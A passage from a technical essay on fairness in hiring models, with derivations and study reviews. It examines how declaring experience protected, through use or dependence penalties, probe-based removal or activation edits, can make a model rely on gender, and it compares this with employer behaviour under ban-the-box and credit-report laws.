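If the model can't use group identity either, the conclusion can change. Liang and colleagues describe a test that reveals exactly who deserves a positive decision in one group but is right only 60% of the time in the other. Without the test, the error rate is 50% in both groups. With it, the rates fall to 0% and 40%, so both groups gain but a gap appears. A regulator that cares only about the gap will ban the test. If the regulator could use group identity, it could make the test less accurate for the first group until both had an error rate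 of 40%, which is better than a ban by any standard in their model. Hiding a relevant feature is hardest to defend when gender remains available, as it does when a developer declares only experience protected.

### When past recruiters preferred men

The second population has 250 experienced men, 250 experienced women, 250 inexperienced men and 250 inexperienced women, so experience and gender are unrelated. The labels now record whom past recruiters hired, and those recruiters preferred men. Accuracy means agreement with their decisions.

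| Group of 250 | Share hired in the past | Extra correct answers from selecting all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced men | 90% | +200 |
| Experienced women | 70% | +100 |
| Other men | 30% | −100 |
| Other women | 10% | −200 |

The last column is the number of past decisions matched by selecting the whole group minus the number matched by rejecting it. For the experienced men, this is 225 minus 25, or 200. Rejecting all 1,000 people would match 500 past decisions, because recruiters rejected half of them.

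With no restriction, the best rule selects the two groups with positive numbers, experienced men and experienced women, and its accuracy is 80%. The rule treats men and women identically, although the labels were biased. The bias makes the hiring probabilities 20 points higher for men at each level of experience, but this is too small a difference to move any group across 50%.

Now suppose the output has to be independent of experience. There are 500 people with experience and 500 without, so for each experienced person the model selects, it must also select someone without experience. Selecting an experienced man adds 0.8 correct answers and selecting a man without experience takes away 0.4, so each such pair adds 0.4. The 250 pairs of men raise the total number of correct answers from 500 to 600. Selecting an experienced woman adds 0.4 and selecting a woman without experience takes away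 0.8, so each pair of women reduces the total by 0.4. The best rule independent of experience therefore selects every man and no women, with an accuracy of 60%.

Here, a dependence penalty produces the outcome in the 2021 warning. Men and women have the same experience, so a rule based on gender alone fully satisfies the penalty. Deleting the experience column would lead to the same rule, because without experience, men had a 60% chance of having been hired and women 40%.

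Being a man adds 20 points to the estimated chance of hiring whether or not the model can use experience, so in one sense gender has the same weight as before. But when the model could use experience, it added 60 points and determined every decision. Without it, the 20 points for gender determine every decision. Changing an applicant's gender would therefore change the decision for every applicant under the restricted rule, but for none under the free rule.

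The result depends on the recruiters' bias. If they had hired 80% of experienced applicants and 20% of the others regardless of gender, every pair would add 0.6 correct answers and take away 0.6, so no rule independent of experience would beat 50%. The result also depends on which attribute the developer declares. If the developer had declared gender, the model could have kept selecting the experienced applicants, because half of them are women. That honest declaration would not have reduced accuracy, but misusing the training by declaring experience lowers it by 20 percentage points and makes the model select only men.

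### The same comparison in a linear model

Real models produce scores as well as yes-or-no answers, and developers can apply penalties at any strength. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left linear models as an open question, because a linear model can give every applicant a different score instead of grouping applicants into cells. But with one declared attribute and one demographic attribute, a short calculation gives the exact weights.

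Let E be experience and G gender, with higher values of G for men. Both are *standardised*, which means rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is ρ, which is positive if men have more experience on average. The label is

Y = βE + γG + noise

where the noise is unrelated to E and G. Here β is the effect of experience, and γ is what gender adds to the prediction once experience is known. In the first population, gender added nothing beyond experience, which corresponds to γ = 0. In the second, the recruiters' preference for men corresponds to a positive γ.

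The model's score is Ŷ = w_E·E + w_G·G. Training chooses the two weights to minimise the average squared error plus a penalty of strength λ. Write a for w_E − β and b for w_G − γ, the distances between the model's weights and the true ones. Since E and G each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the average squared error is

a² + b² + 2ρab + variance of the noise

Without a penalty, the minimum is at a = 0 and b = 0, so the model learns the true weights.

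**Use penalty.** Add λ·w_E², which penalises the weight on experience. At the minimum, a small change in either weight makes no difference, so both derivatives are zero. The derivative with respect to w_G gives b = −ρa. For every unit of weight that experience loses, gender gains ρ units. The derivative with respect to w_E gives a + ρb + λw_E = 0, and combining the two equations gives

w_E = β(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + λ)

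w_G = γ + ρβλ / (1 − ρ² + λ)

As λ grows, the weight on experience goes to zero and the weight on gender approaches γ + ρβ. Gender would get the same weight if the developer deleted the experience column.

**Dependence penalty.** Add λ·Cov(Ŷ, E)² instead. Cov is the covariance, which here equals w_E + ρw_G. Call it C. The two derivatives now give

a + ρb + λC = 0

b + ρa + λρC = 0

Multiply the first equation by ρ and subtract it from the second. The terms with a and C cancel, leaving (1 − ρ²)b = 0. Unless experience and gender are perfectly correlated, b must be zero. Putting that into the first equation gives

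w_G = γ

w_E = (β − λργ) / (1 + λ)

The weight on gender stays at γ however strong the penalty is. The model responds to the penalty by changing only its weight on experience, which becomes negative if γ is positive and the penalty is strong enough.

The table shows both penalties for ρ = 0.4 and β = 1. Each cell gives the weight on experience and then the weight on gender.

| Strength λ | Use penalty, γ = 0 | Dependence penalty, γ = 0 | Use penalty, γ = 0.3 | Dependence penalty, γ = 0.3 |
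|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.30 | 1, 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.46, 0.22 | 0.50, 0 | 0.46, 0.52 | 0.44, 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.08, 0.37 | 0.09, 0 | 0.08, 0.67 | −0.02, 0.30 |
| Without limit | 0, 0.40 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.70 | −0.12, 0.30 |

With unbiased labels (γ = 0), the use penalty causes a model that had ignored gender to give it a weight of up to 0.40. The dependence penalty leaves gender's weight at zero and shrinks the score until everyone gets the same one.

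With γ = 0.3, the use penalty more than doubles gender's weight, from 0.30 to 0.70. The dependence penalty leaves that weight at 0.30, but gender's share of the total weight (ignoring signs) rises from 23% to 71% because the weight on experience shrinks. Even 71% understates the change, because at the limit the model uses experience only to subtract the part of gender that experience predicts, which makes the score 0.3 × (G − 0.4E).

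The result for the dependence penalty also holds with more than two features. Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, first remove from each ordinary feature the part that the declared attributes predict linearly. They then penalise the squared weights on the declared attributes and leave the other weights unpenalised. The adjusted features are uncorrelated with the declared attributes, so their weights are the same at every penalty strength. With one E and one G, this penalty is identical to the covariance penalty above. They designed the method for attributes such as gender and race, but the algebra is the same if a developer declares experience and treats gender as an ordinary feature.

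Scutari and colleagues also describe an exception. An earlier method, by Komiyama and colleagues, limits the proportion of the score's variance that comes from the declared attributes, whereas the covariance penalty limits the amount. Training can reduce the proportion by increasing the total variance. In a simulated example, Scutari and colleagues found that this raised the weights on the other features above their ordinary values.

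The same thing happens with E and G. When ρ = 0.4, β = 1, γ = 0 and experience may account for at most 10% of the score's variance, minimizing the error requires a weight of about 0.33 on gender, in favour of either men or women, although gender predicts nothing that experience doesn't. Using gender adds variance to the score, which lets the model keep a little more of experience's contribution within the 10% limit. If the limit is zero, the added variance no longer helps, and gender's weight returns to γ.

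### What the warning requires

A use penalty on experience therefore raises the weight on gender whenever experience predicts the labels and men have more of it. A dependence penalty that works as intended raises only gender's share, and only if gender helps predict the labels after accounting for experience. Since ADS imposes a dependence penalty, the warning that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues gave about their own method holds only if gender meets that condition or the penalty works imperfectly.

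Real hiring records probably meet the condition on labels quite often. One reason is the preference for men that fairness training is supposed to remove. Another is that even unprejudiced recruiters consider things that never reach the training data, such as how an interview went or what a former manager said on the phone. If a relevant feature of this kind is more common among men than among women with the same experience, gender will help to predict the labels for the reason in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem. Making the output independent of experience doesn't make up for these missing features.

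The penalty also often fails to remove the declared attribute completely. In six of the nine main ADS experiments, a probe trained afterwards still predicted the attribute better than chance, by 0.5 to 8.2 points. Removal was weaker in the separate test on tweets labelled with both age and gender, where scrubbing age alone only reduced the probe's F1 score for age from 66.5 to 61.5, with chance at 50.

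Suppose that, in the first population, the best possible probe can tell experienced applicants from the others 58% of the time after scrubbing. A selection rule is also a guess at who is experienced, so it can't do better than the probe, and the difference between p₁ and p₀ can be at most 16 percentage points. By the earlier formula, accuracy can then reach 56.4%. Selecting 70% of men and 30% of women reaches this accuracy, and so does selecting 58% of experienced applicants and 42% of the others without regard to gender. The two rules also leave the same dependence on experience, so neither the accuracy term nor an even-handed penalty favours one over the other.

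An actual discriminator, though, may not detect all clues to experience equally well. It is likely to learn strong clues first, such as job titles and employment dates, and it may largely miss weak ones such as gender. Training would then suppress the job titles and dates but not gender. For the clues that the discriminator misses, ADS behaves like a use penalty, and training encourages the model to select by gender even if the labels are unbiased.

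A developer can create a similar problem by deleting the experience column as well as applying a dependence penalty. The linear model then has only gender to work with, and its weight is

w_G = (γ + ρβ) / (1 + λρ²)

With γ = 0 and the same values of ρ and β as before, gender's weight is 0.40 without a penalty and still 0.15 at λ = 10. If the model had kept the experience column, gender's weight would have been zero throughout. A very strong penalty eventually removes gender, even when the labels are biased, because the model can no longer use experience to cancel the link between gender and experience. But this works only if the two are correlated. They weren't in the second population, so no penalty on experience would have stopped the model from selecting only men.

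## What experiments on models show

No published experiment appears to have declared a job-relevant feature such as experience protected and then measured how much the model relied on gender, race or age. The evidence is indirect and comes from studies that declared a different attribute protected, such as gender or the background of a photograph, and recorded which other features the model used. In most of these studies, the model could do its task well without the declared attribute. A hiring model that can no longer use experience would benefit much more from a substitute, so the studies may understate the risk from a use penalty.

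### Hair length in a simulated hiring test

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) simulated 2,000 job applicants. The men averaged 11 years of experience and the women 5, and the women had longer hair. Past hiring depended only on experience, and an applicant's chance of being hired passed 50% at about ten years. An ordinary classifier trained on these records selected applicants by experience and did not use hair length.

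The researchers then declared gender protected and applied an existing method, a form of dependence penalty, that limits the correlation between gender and the classifier's output. The method uses gender during training but withholds it from the finished classifier, so the classifier couldn't add points for being a woman and added them for long hair instead. This nearly equalised the hiring rates, with women's at 105% of men's. But the new rule rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience whom the old rule would have hired. It also accepted several long-haired men whom the old rule would have rejected.

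Hair length gained weight because it could cancel the link between experience and gender. Lipton and colleagues point out that this gives developers a reason to add features that predict the attribute declared protected but not the outcome, because these help the method reach its target. They prefer to use gender openly and set a separate threshold for each group, which preserves the ranking by experience within each group.

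The misuse reverses these roles. Experience becomes the attribute declared protected, which the finished classifier doesn't receive, and gender becomes an ordinary input that can stand in for experience, as hair length did for gender. If men have more experience, the classifier can cancel the link between experience and its decisions by lowering men's scores.

A linear example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the classifier receives only a test score and gender. Experience has a correlation of 0.5 with the test score and 0.4 with being a man, and the test score is related to gender only through experience. The label depends on the test score and experience, each with a weight of 1, and not on gender. With all variables standardised and a very strong dependence penalty on experience, the best weights are 0.36 on the test score and −0.45 on being a man. Gender now counts for more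 than the test score, in favour of women. If the developer instead only deletes the experience column, being a man gets a weight of +0.31, because it is correlated with the missing experience.

Both versions of the misuse make the classifier use gender, but they favour opposite groups. Keeping experience as an input avoids the first problem, because the model can use experience itself to cancel the link, as the linear derivation showed.

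Lipton and colleagues found the same side effect in real data, though it was small. They used about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science, where faculty had approved men and women at nearly equal rates. They then introduced a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features gave only weak clues to gender. Given a random woman and man, a model could tell which was the woman 59% of the time. In the half of the data kept for testing, the fairness method turned 43 admissions into rejections. Five of those students were women, and their other features resembled men's. Many of the students who gained a place were men whose features resembled women's.

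### Probes that point in the wrong direction

Null-space projection (INLP) and adversarial training both use a probe or discriminator to find the declared attribute in a representation. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that this step often goes wrong even under ideal conditions.

Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for profession and one for gender, and the gender number separates men from women perfectly. An ideal probe for gender would use only that number. But standard training tends towards the boundary with the widest *margin*, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. If profession is linked to gender among those examples, tilting the boundary so that it also depends on profession widens the margin. The trained probe therefore uses profession too, although this doesn't make it more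 accurate.

INLP then removes the tilted direction instead of the gender direction. Suppose the probe has a weight of 1 on profession and 2 on gender. After one projection, the number that used to hold profession becomes

0.8 × profession − 0.4 × gender

Gender did not previously affect a classifier that used only the profession score, but now it does. Two people who both had a profession score of 1, but gender scores of 3 and −3, now have profession scores of −0.4 and 2. A classifier with its threshold at zero therefore puts them in different classes.

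Kumar and colleagues use gender and profession only to illustrate the argument. Their experiments covered four other tasks:

- detecting whether a sentence contains a number word, with sentence length declared
- detecting whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words such as "never" declared (a dataset called MultiNLI)
- detecting whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender declared
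- classifying the sentiment of a tweet, with the author's race declared

The INLP tests started with classifiers that didn't use the declared attribute, because they were trained only on examples with the same value of it. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged, but INLP damaged it whenever the attribute and the label were correlated. Accuracy eventually fell to the level of guessing on the number-word task and MultiNLI, and below 60% on both tweet tasks.

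Stopping INLP early is the usual way to avoid this damage, but it can leave the classifier in the mixed state of the two-number example. On the number-word task, where sentence length and label agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop at about the seventh projection. At that point, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP started.

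Adversarial training has a related problem. Two representations can both hold the discriminator to 50% accuracy even if one still contains the declared attribute. If that one gives the main classifier a wider margin, training favors it. On MultiNLI, adversarial training reduced the classifier's reliance on negation words but didn't eliminate it. On the two tweet tasks, it made no significant difference compared with ordinary training. When the researchers started from a MultiNLI classifier that didn't use negation, adversarial training caused it to do so.

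In these experiments, the classifiers came to rely on the declared attribute itself. If the same happened when a developer declared experience protected, the model would continue to use experience, and the misuse would be less effective. Reliance on gender would come from the tilted probe, which gives weight to gender as well as experience. Suppose a probe for experience has a weight of 2 on experience and 1 on being a man. One projection turns the experience number into 0.2 × experience − 0.4 × gender. A classifier that had selected by experience alone now gives gender twice as much weight as experience, in favour of women. This assumes the developer leaves the classifier unchanged. If the developer retrains its last layer, as Ravfogel and colleagues did, the new weights will depend on the labels and could favour men.

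Kumar and colleagues suggest training on pairs of edited texts instead, much as counterfactual logit pairing does. This penalizes the model for using the declared feature and, if the pairs are well made, has the advantage of leaving correlated features alone. When an honest developer declares gender protected, the model can therefore still use profession, but when a developer declares experience protected, the model can still use gender as a substitute.

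### Removing one shortcut when there are several

Computer-vision researchers study *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to the task. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens to one shortcut when a method removes another. They built UrbanCars, a set of images that each show a car against a background with another object beside it. The task is to tell city cars such as sedans from country cars such as trucks. In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time (an alley for a sedan, a forest road for a truck), and so does the object (a fire hydrant for a sedan, a cow for a truck).

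Ordinary training reached 97.6% accuracy on images with the usual mix of backgrounds and objects. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when only one of the two clues, the background or the object, was misleading. Group DRO puts more weight on the groups with the largest errors, and subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size.

| Declared attribute | Method | Misleading background | Misleading object |
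|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | −15.3 | −11.2 |
| Background | Group DRO | −4.2 | −26.9 |
| Background | Subsampling | +1.3 | −36.4 |
| Object | Group DRO | −31.4 | −0.5 |
| Object | Subsampling | −60.2 | +2.5 |
| Both | Group DRO | −10.9 | −3.6 |
| Both | Subsampling | −4.7 | −0.3 |

When only one shortcut was declared, the model became less sensitive to that shortcut and much more sensitive to the other. Two other methods showed the same pattern. Declaring both shortcuts prevented this, but subsampling then left so few images that accuracy on the usual mix fell to 71.1%.

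The effect was weaker in ordinary photographs. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet carry a watermark, and models learn to associate watermarks with cartons. Adding a watermark to test images raised one model's accuracy on cartons by 30 points before training meant to reduce its reliance on texture, and by 36 points afterward. But ImageNet's test set has only 50 images per class, so the difference is three images.

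Group DRO and subsampling change how much each training image counts, so they are not strictly use penalties or dependence penalties. They resemble use penalties because they make the declared attribute less useful and leave the model free to use every other feature. A dependence penalty applied separately to each type of car would also allow the substitution, because background and object are unrelated among cars of the same type. An overall dependence penalty would discourage it, because background and object agree in about 90% of the training images.

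### Why the other feature takes over

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the Whac-a-Mole effect with a simple model in which every feature has a *salience*. In one version, a feature that matches the label with probability p has a salience of log(p / (1 − p)). The classifier adds the saliences of the features that point to the right answer, subtracts those of the features that point to the wrong one, and is correct if the total is positive. Removing a feature takes its salience out of the total and leaves the other saliences unchanged.

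Suppose experience matches past hiring decisions 80% of the time and gender matches them 60% of the time, as in the second population in the last section. Their saliences are 1.39 and 0.41. If past recruiters hired an experienced woman, the total is 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98, and the classifier selects her. Without the experience term, the total is −0.41, and it rejects her. Gender's salience hasn't changed, but experience no longer outweighs it, which matches the linear result for a dependence penalty. Alavi's model assumes that the features are unrelated among people with the same label, so it leaves out the extra weight that gender gains as a clue to experience under a use penalty.

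Alavi proves that removing a shortcut can make a classifier less accurate for some groups, but never for the group where it does worst. This is reassuring about honest uses, but the theorem applies only to shortcuts. Experience in a hiring model is what Alavi calls the *core* feature, the one that should determine the answer, so the guarantee does not cover declaring it protected.

Another theorem, about training on edited examples, comes closer to the misuse. This method is related to the use penalties that compare pairs of texts. A program changes a suspected shortcut in an example but keeps the label, and the model is trained on the result. Some edits mistakenly change the core feature too. Alavi proves that a single such edit can make the model ignore the core feature entirely if the training data contain no other errors and at least one shortcut remains.

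After one bad edit, the core feature contradicts one label, while the remaining shortcut still matches all of them. A model that has to fit every example perfectly can do so with the shortcut alone, and in the limit of long training it gives the core feature no weight. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one such edit reduced accuracy in the worst group to zero after 873 training steps.

The result is fragile. A single ordinary example in which the remaining shortcut points the wrong way is enough to give the core feature some weight again, and real hiring records contain many such examples. For imperfect data with one remaining shortcut, Alavi's formula for the tolerable share of bad edits is

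(p − q) / (2p − 1)

where p is how often the core feature matches the label and q is how often the shortcut does. With experience at 80% and gender at 60%, the limit is one third. Occasional mistakes in editing would therefore do little harm here. But a developer who declares experience protected tells the program to change experience and keep the label as a matter of course. If the program sets experience at random in every example, it makes the wrong change half the time, which is well over the limit, and experience ends up with no weight.

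Alavi tested the theory on deep networks, with mixed results. In the first test, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added shortcuts, such as a coloured border, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. The theory predicted well which groups would lose accuracy, with 97.6% of statistically significant changes going in the predicted direction. Bad edits harmed the network, but they didn't cause the sudden collapse that the theory predicted. With all four shortcuts removed and 30% of edits bad, accuracy in the worst group fell from 73.3% to 54.7%.

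The second test used photographs of land birds and water birds, with the background and a watermark as shortcuts. Bad edits pasted in a bird of the other kind but kept the old label. With only the background removed, making 5% of the edits bad reduced accuracy in the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. The share of pictures with a swapped bird that the network classified by the bird fell from 90% to 18%. This is the best experimental evidence that training against a relevant feature can push a network towards an irrelevant one, although the irrelevant feature here was a watermark, not a person's gender.

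### Protecting one demographic attribute and measuring another

In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023), Chen, Sarro and colleagues measured how protecting one demographic attribute affects fairness for another. They applied 11 methods to five datasets on income, reoffending, credit default and healthcare use. When a method protected only one attribute, such as sex, fairness for the other, such as race, became worse in 57.5% of cases on average. The decline was both large and statistically significant in 29.1% of cases, which is stronger evidence of harm, because a method with no real effect on the other attribute would still make its fairness slightly worse about half the time. For adversarial debiasing, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, the two figures were 64.2% and 40.0%.

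Chen and colleagues also found less harm where the two attributes were positively correlated, meaning that people in the advantaged group for one tended to be in the advantaged group for the other. This makes sense for a dependence penalty, because if men have more experience, making a model's output independent of experience also narrows the gap between men and women. The pattern comes from only ten combinations of dataset and attribute, and the correlations were all weak, between −0.07 and 0.10.

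Later studies differ on how common such side effects are, and their results depend heavily on the debiasing method. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) reports that several methods worsened bias on the other attribute by no more than 5%, while two others worsened it considerably more. In language models, *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one kind of bias often increased another. But *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) found that a different method, which targeted gender and race, also improved scores for religion, nationality and physical appearance.

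The two-attribute test of the Adversarial Scrubber (ADS) also points away from the warning. As mentioned earlier, scrubbing age alone from tweets took some of the information about gender with it. The full results are odder than that suggests:

| Attribute scrubbed | Probe's F1 for age | Probe's F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 69.3 |
| Age | 61.5 | 62.6 |
| Gender | 60.6 | 64.2 |
| Both | 53.8 | 54.4 |

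Scrubbing age removed slightly more information about gender than scrubbing gender did, and scrubbing gender removed slightly more about age than scrubbing age did. These small differences suggest that training against a single discriminator removed personal information in general, not just the declared attribute. If ADS did the same when a developer declared experience protected, gender would also become harder for the classifier to use.

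There are two reasons not to rely on this result. First, the classifier's task was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, and it scored about 88.6 whether Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues removed age or gender. The task evidently required neither, so removing one left no lost accuracy for the other to make up. In hiring, removing experience would lower accuracy, and a classifier could recover some of it by using gender if gender helps to predict the labels. Second, as noted earlier, a probe's scores don't show how much the classifier relies on gender.

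### Language models that screen résumés

Many employers now use large language models to read applications, and researchers can edit these models' internal states without retraining them. Karvonen and Marks (2025) used this to remove race and gender in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They first asked models to decide whom to interview, using real IT résumés with names that signalled race and gender. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests. But when they added realistic details, such as a company description or a rule to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

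The researchers then edited the *activations*, the lists of numbers that a model computes in each layer as it reads. For gender, they averaged the activations for texts about men and for texts about women, and took the difference as the gender direction. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation along that direction to the midpoint between the two averages. If texts about men averaged 4 along this direction and texts about women averaged −2, they moved every activation to 1. They did the same for race.

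This reduced the differences in interview rates to under 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to under 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group. In tests without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points, so the models still seemed to judge qualifications much as before.

A developer could apply the same edit to experience by averaging activations for experienced and inexperienced applicants. If the experienced applicants were mostly men, the difference between the averages would include gender, and the edit would remove some of both. The edit would leave gender largely alone if the two groups had the same share of men. The model would not learn a new substitute in either case, because no training follows the edit. Any weight it already gave to gender would remain and decide more cases, as in Alavi's model. The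 risk from a use penalty returns if the developer then trains the edited model on past hiring decisions.

The weight that language models already give to demographics varies between studies in both size and direction. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same qualifications but different signs of gender and race. In all ten combinations of model and assigned role, the male versions received salary estimates that were 1% to 3% higher on average. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that changing only the languages listed on an anonymised résumé changed how often models preferred it, although none of the jobs explicitly required a language. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender. Declaring the same job-relevant features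 protected could therefore favour men with one model, women with another, and neither with a third.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* also reports an experiment on qualities that employers might consider relevant. Models' activations were adjusted along directions for several attributes of an applicant, and the adjustments for adaptability and collaboration significantly changed the chance of a job offer. Developers can therefore manipulate such qualities inside a model, as well as race and gender. The experiment tested whether these qualities affect hiring, but not whether a model relies more on demographics without them.

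*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) uses a design that could answer the second question. It generates candidates from public labour-market data, gives each one measured qualifications and stated demographics, and measures how much weight a model gives each of these attributes in its decisions. The models it tested favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates. Measuring the same weights before and after removing experience would test the 2021 warning directly. Researchers would need to run the test both with and without retraining, since only a retrained model can learn to use gender in place of experience.

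## What employers did when information was withheld

Many US states and cities have passed laws that hide a fact about job applicants from employers, such as a criminal record or a bad credit history. Employers can often still guess an applicant's race and sex from the name. A trained model whose developer has deleted the experience column is in much the same position. Phelps's model predicts that both the employer and the trained model will give more weight to group membership. Economists have tested whether employers do this.

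### Removing the question about criminal records

Many application forms have a box to tick if the applicant has a criminal conviction. *Ban-the-box* laws make employers remove it. Employers may still check for a record later, but in New Jersey they must wait until after the first interview, and in New York City until they have made a conditional job offer. Hawaii passed the first such law in 1998, according to HR Dive, a trade publication. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) cites a 2021 count of 37 states and 150 cities and counties with some version of the law. Supporters expected the laws to help Black men in particular, because Black men are more likely to have records. Some worried that employers who couldn't see whether an applicant had a record would guess based on race.

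Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested how employers responded to laws that stopped them from asking about criminal records on job applications. They sent about 15,000 online applications from invented young men for entry-level jobs, mostly at chain restaurants and shops, in New Jersey and New York City before and after each place's law took effect in 2015. The applications went out in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. The researchers randomly assigned whether each man had a felony conviction, whether he had a year's gap in his work history, and whether he had a high school diploma or a GED, an equivalent certificate earned by exam. Some employers had never asked about records, so the researchers could use them to estimate what would have changed without the law.

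At employers with the criminal-record box, applicants without a conviction got 63% more callbacks than those with one. White applicants got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants, a difference that is not statistically significant, according to J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*. After the same employers removed the box, white applicants got 43% more, and their lead grew from 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points.

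A 2016 draft by Agan and Starr shows who gained and lost at these employers. The last column subtracts 1.3 points because callbacks rose by that much over the same months at employers that had never had the box.

| Applicants | Callbacks before | Callbacks after | Change, less the general rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, with a record | 8.8% | 15% | +4.9 points |
| White, no record | 13.8% | 15% | −0.1 |
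| Black, with a record | 8.4% | 11% | +1.3 |
| Black, no record | 12.7% | 11% | −3.0 |

White men with records gained the most, and Black men without records lost the most. In the same way, deleting experience in the first of the two invented populations discussed earlier gave inexperienced men jobs at the expense of experienced women.

Employers' guesses about records may not explain all of this. Agan and Starr mention that some employers might refuse Black applicants out of prejudice and also refuse anyone with a record. At such an employer, removing the box changes nothing for Black applicants but helps white men with records. That could explain part of white applicants' gain, but not the 3-point loss among Black men without records, because these employers weren't calling them back even before the box was removed.

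### Employers guessed badly

In Phelps's model, the employer knows the true average of each group, but the employers in this experiment apparently didn't. In a national survey, 29.4% of young Black men without a college degree had a criminal conviction, compared with 24.7% of young white men. Agan and Starr concluded that employers relied on an exaggerated impression of this difference.

The table shows roughly how exaggerated it was. Without the general rise, white applicants' callback rate after the change was 13.7%, almost exactly the old rate for white men without records. Black applicants' rate was 9.7%, about 70% of the way down from the old rate for Black men without records to the old rate for those with records. If employers were simply averaging over their guesses about who had a record, they acted as though 2% of the white applicants and 70% of the Black applicants had convictions.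 Sampling error could change both figures a good deal, but hardly enough to bring them near 25% and 29%.

Employers also ignored the difference between a GED and a high school diploma, which predicted convictions much better than race did. In the same survey, 43% of young men with a GED had a conviction by age 25, compared with 18% of those with a diploma. This 25-point gap is more than five times the gap between Black and white men, so an employer dispassionately estimating the chance of a conviction would have considered the diploma first. Yet a GED made no significant difference to callbacks, and removing the box did not significantly change how much weight employers gave it.

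### Whether fewer Black men found work

*The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2020) measures employment rather than callbacks, using data from 2004 to 2014 from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly government survey. States and cities adopted ban-the-box laws at different times, which let the researchers compare changes in places that had just adopted one with changes elsewhere. They focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the group most likely to have left prison recently.

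After a law took effect, employment fell by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%, among Black men in this group. It fell by 2.3 points among Hispanic men, but that estimate was only marginally significant. Some of the detail is consistent with employers using race to guess who had a record. Doleac and Hansen found smaller effects where Black or Hispanic people made up more of the population, and larger ones when unemployment was high. An employer with few applicants, or with mostly Black applicants, can't easily turn away all the young Black men. Older Black men without degrees, who are less likely to have a recent conviction, became more likely to have a job.

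The finding has not held up very well. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected the coding of some laws and reran the analysis. The CPS results were much the same as before. The American Community Survey (ACS), another government survey, showed no significant effect, and the difference between the two surveys was statistically significant. Doleac and Hansen had preferred the CPS because the ACS changed its employment questions in 2008. But the ACS is much larger, and Burton and Wasser note that it can better detect an effect of the size found in the CPS. They could not find a convincing reason why the surveys disagree.

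Kaestner and Wang extended the CPS analysis to 2019. They reproduced the fall for 2004 to 2014, but found a statistically insignificant rise of about 2 points for 2014 to 2019, when many more laws covered private employers. They also traced the early result to laws that covered only state government jobs. Those laws appeared to cut young Black men's employment by 10 points, but only about 2% of the sample worked for a state, so employment would have fallen by only about 2 points even if all of those men had lost their jobs. Even in areas where state jobs were common, the effect was close to zero. Kaestner and Wang think the original finding is probably spurious, but they admit that they could have missed a small real effect with their data.

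In one tally of seven studies, which asked somewhat different questions, two found that ban-the-box laws helped employment, three found no effect and two found harm. The results may be mixed partly because many employers don't comply. In the Minneapolis–St Paul area, 21% of businesses still asked about criminal records on their application forms in 2016.

There is good evidence that some employers called back fewer Black men without criminal records after removing the question about records from their applications, but poor evidence that Black men's employment fell nationally. The callback experiment is more useful than the national employment evidence for understanding how decision-makers respond to missing information, because the researchers knew which employers had removed the question and controlled everything else on the form.

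Employers who can't see criminal records may use something other than race as a substitute. Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, studied hiring data from a Texas medical centre that banned the box voluntarily in 2014. The ban did little or nothing to help people with criminal records get a conditional offer, and people with drink-driving convictions did slightly worse. Offer rates didn't always fall most for the offences the employer had minded most when it could see them, which suggests that managers weren't simply asking about records in secret. Weiss and colleagues suspect that managers gave more weight to personality traits associated with certain offences. They found no sign that managers became less willing to hire men, who more often have criminal records, and they had no data on race.

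### Credit reports and drug tests

Several states have also restricted employers' use of credit reports. Clifford and Shoag (2016), in *No More Credit Score*, found that these bans raised employment in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, as intended. Ballance, Clifford and Shoag found the same in a later version. But employers also began to ask for more education and experience in job advertisements, so they were replacing credit reports with other signals. In a summary of the research, Shoag adds that the bans left Black people and people under 22 relatively worse off.

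When information was withheld from these employers, some of the features they used instead were task-relevant. A developer who declares experience protected removes one of their main substitutes.

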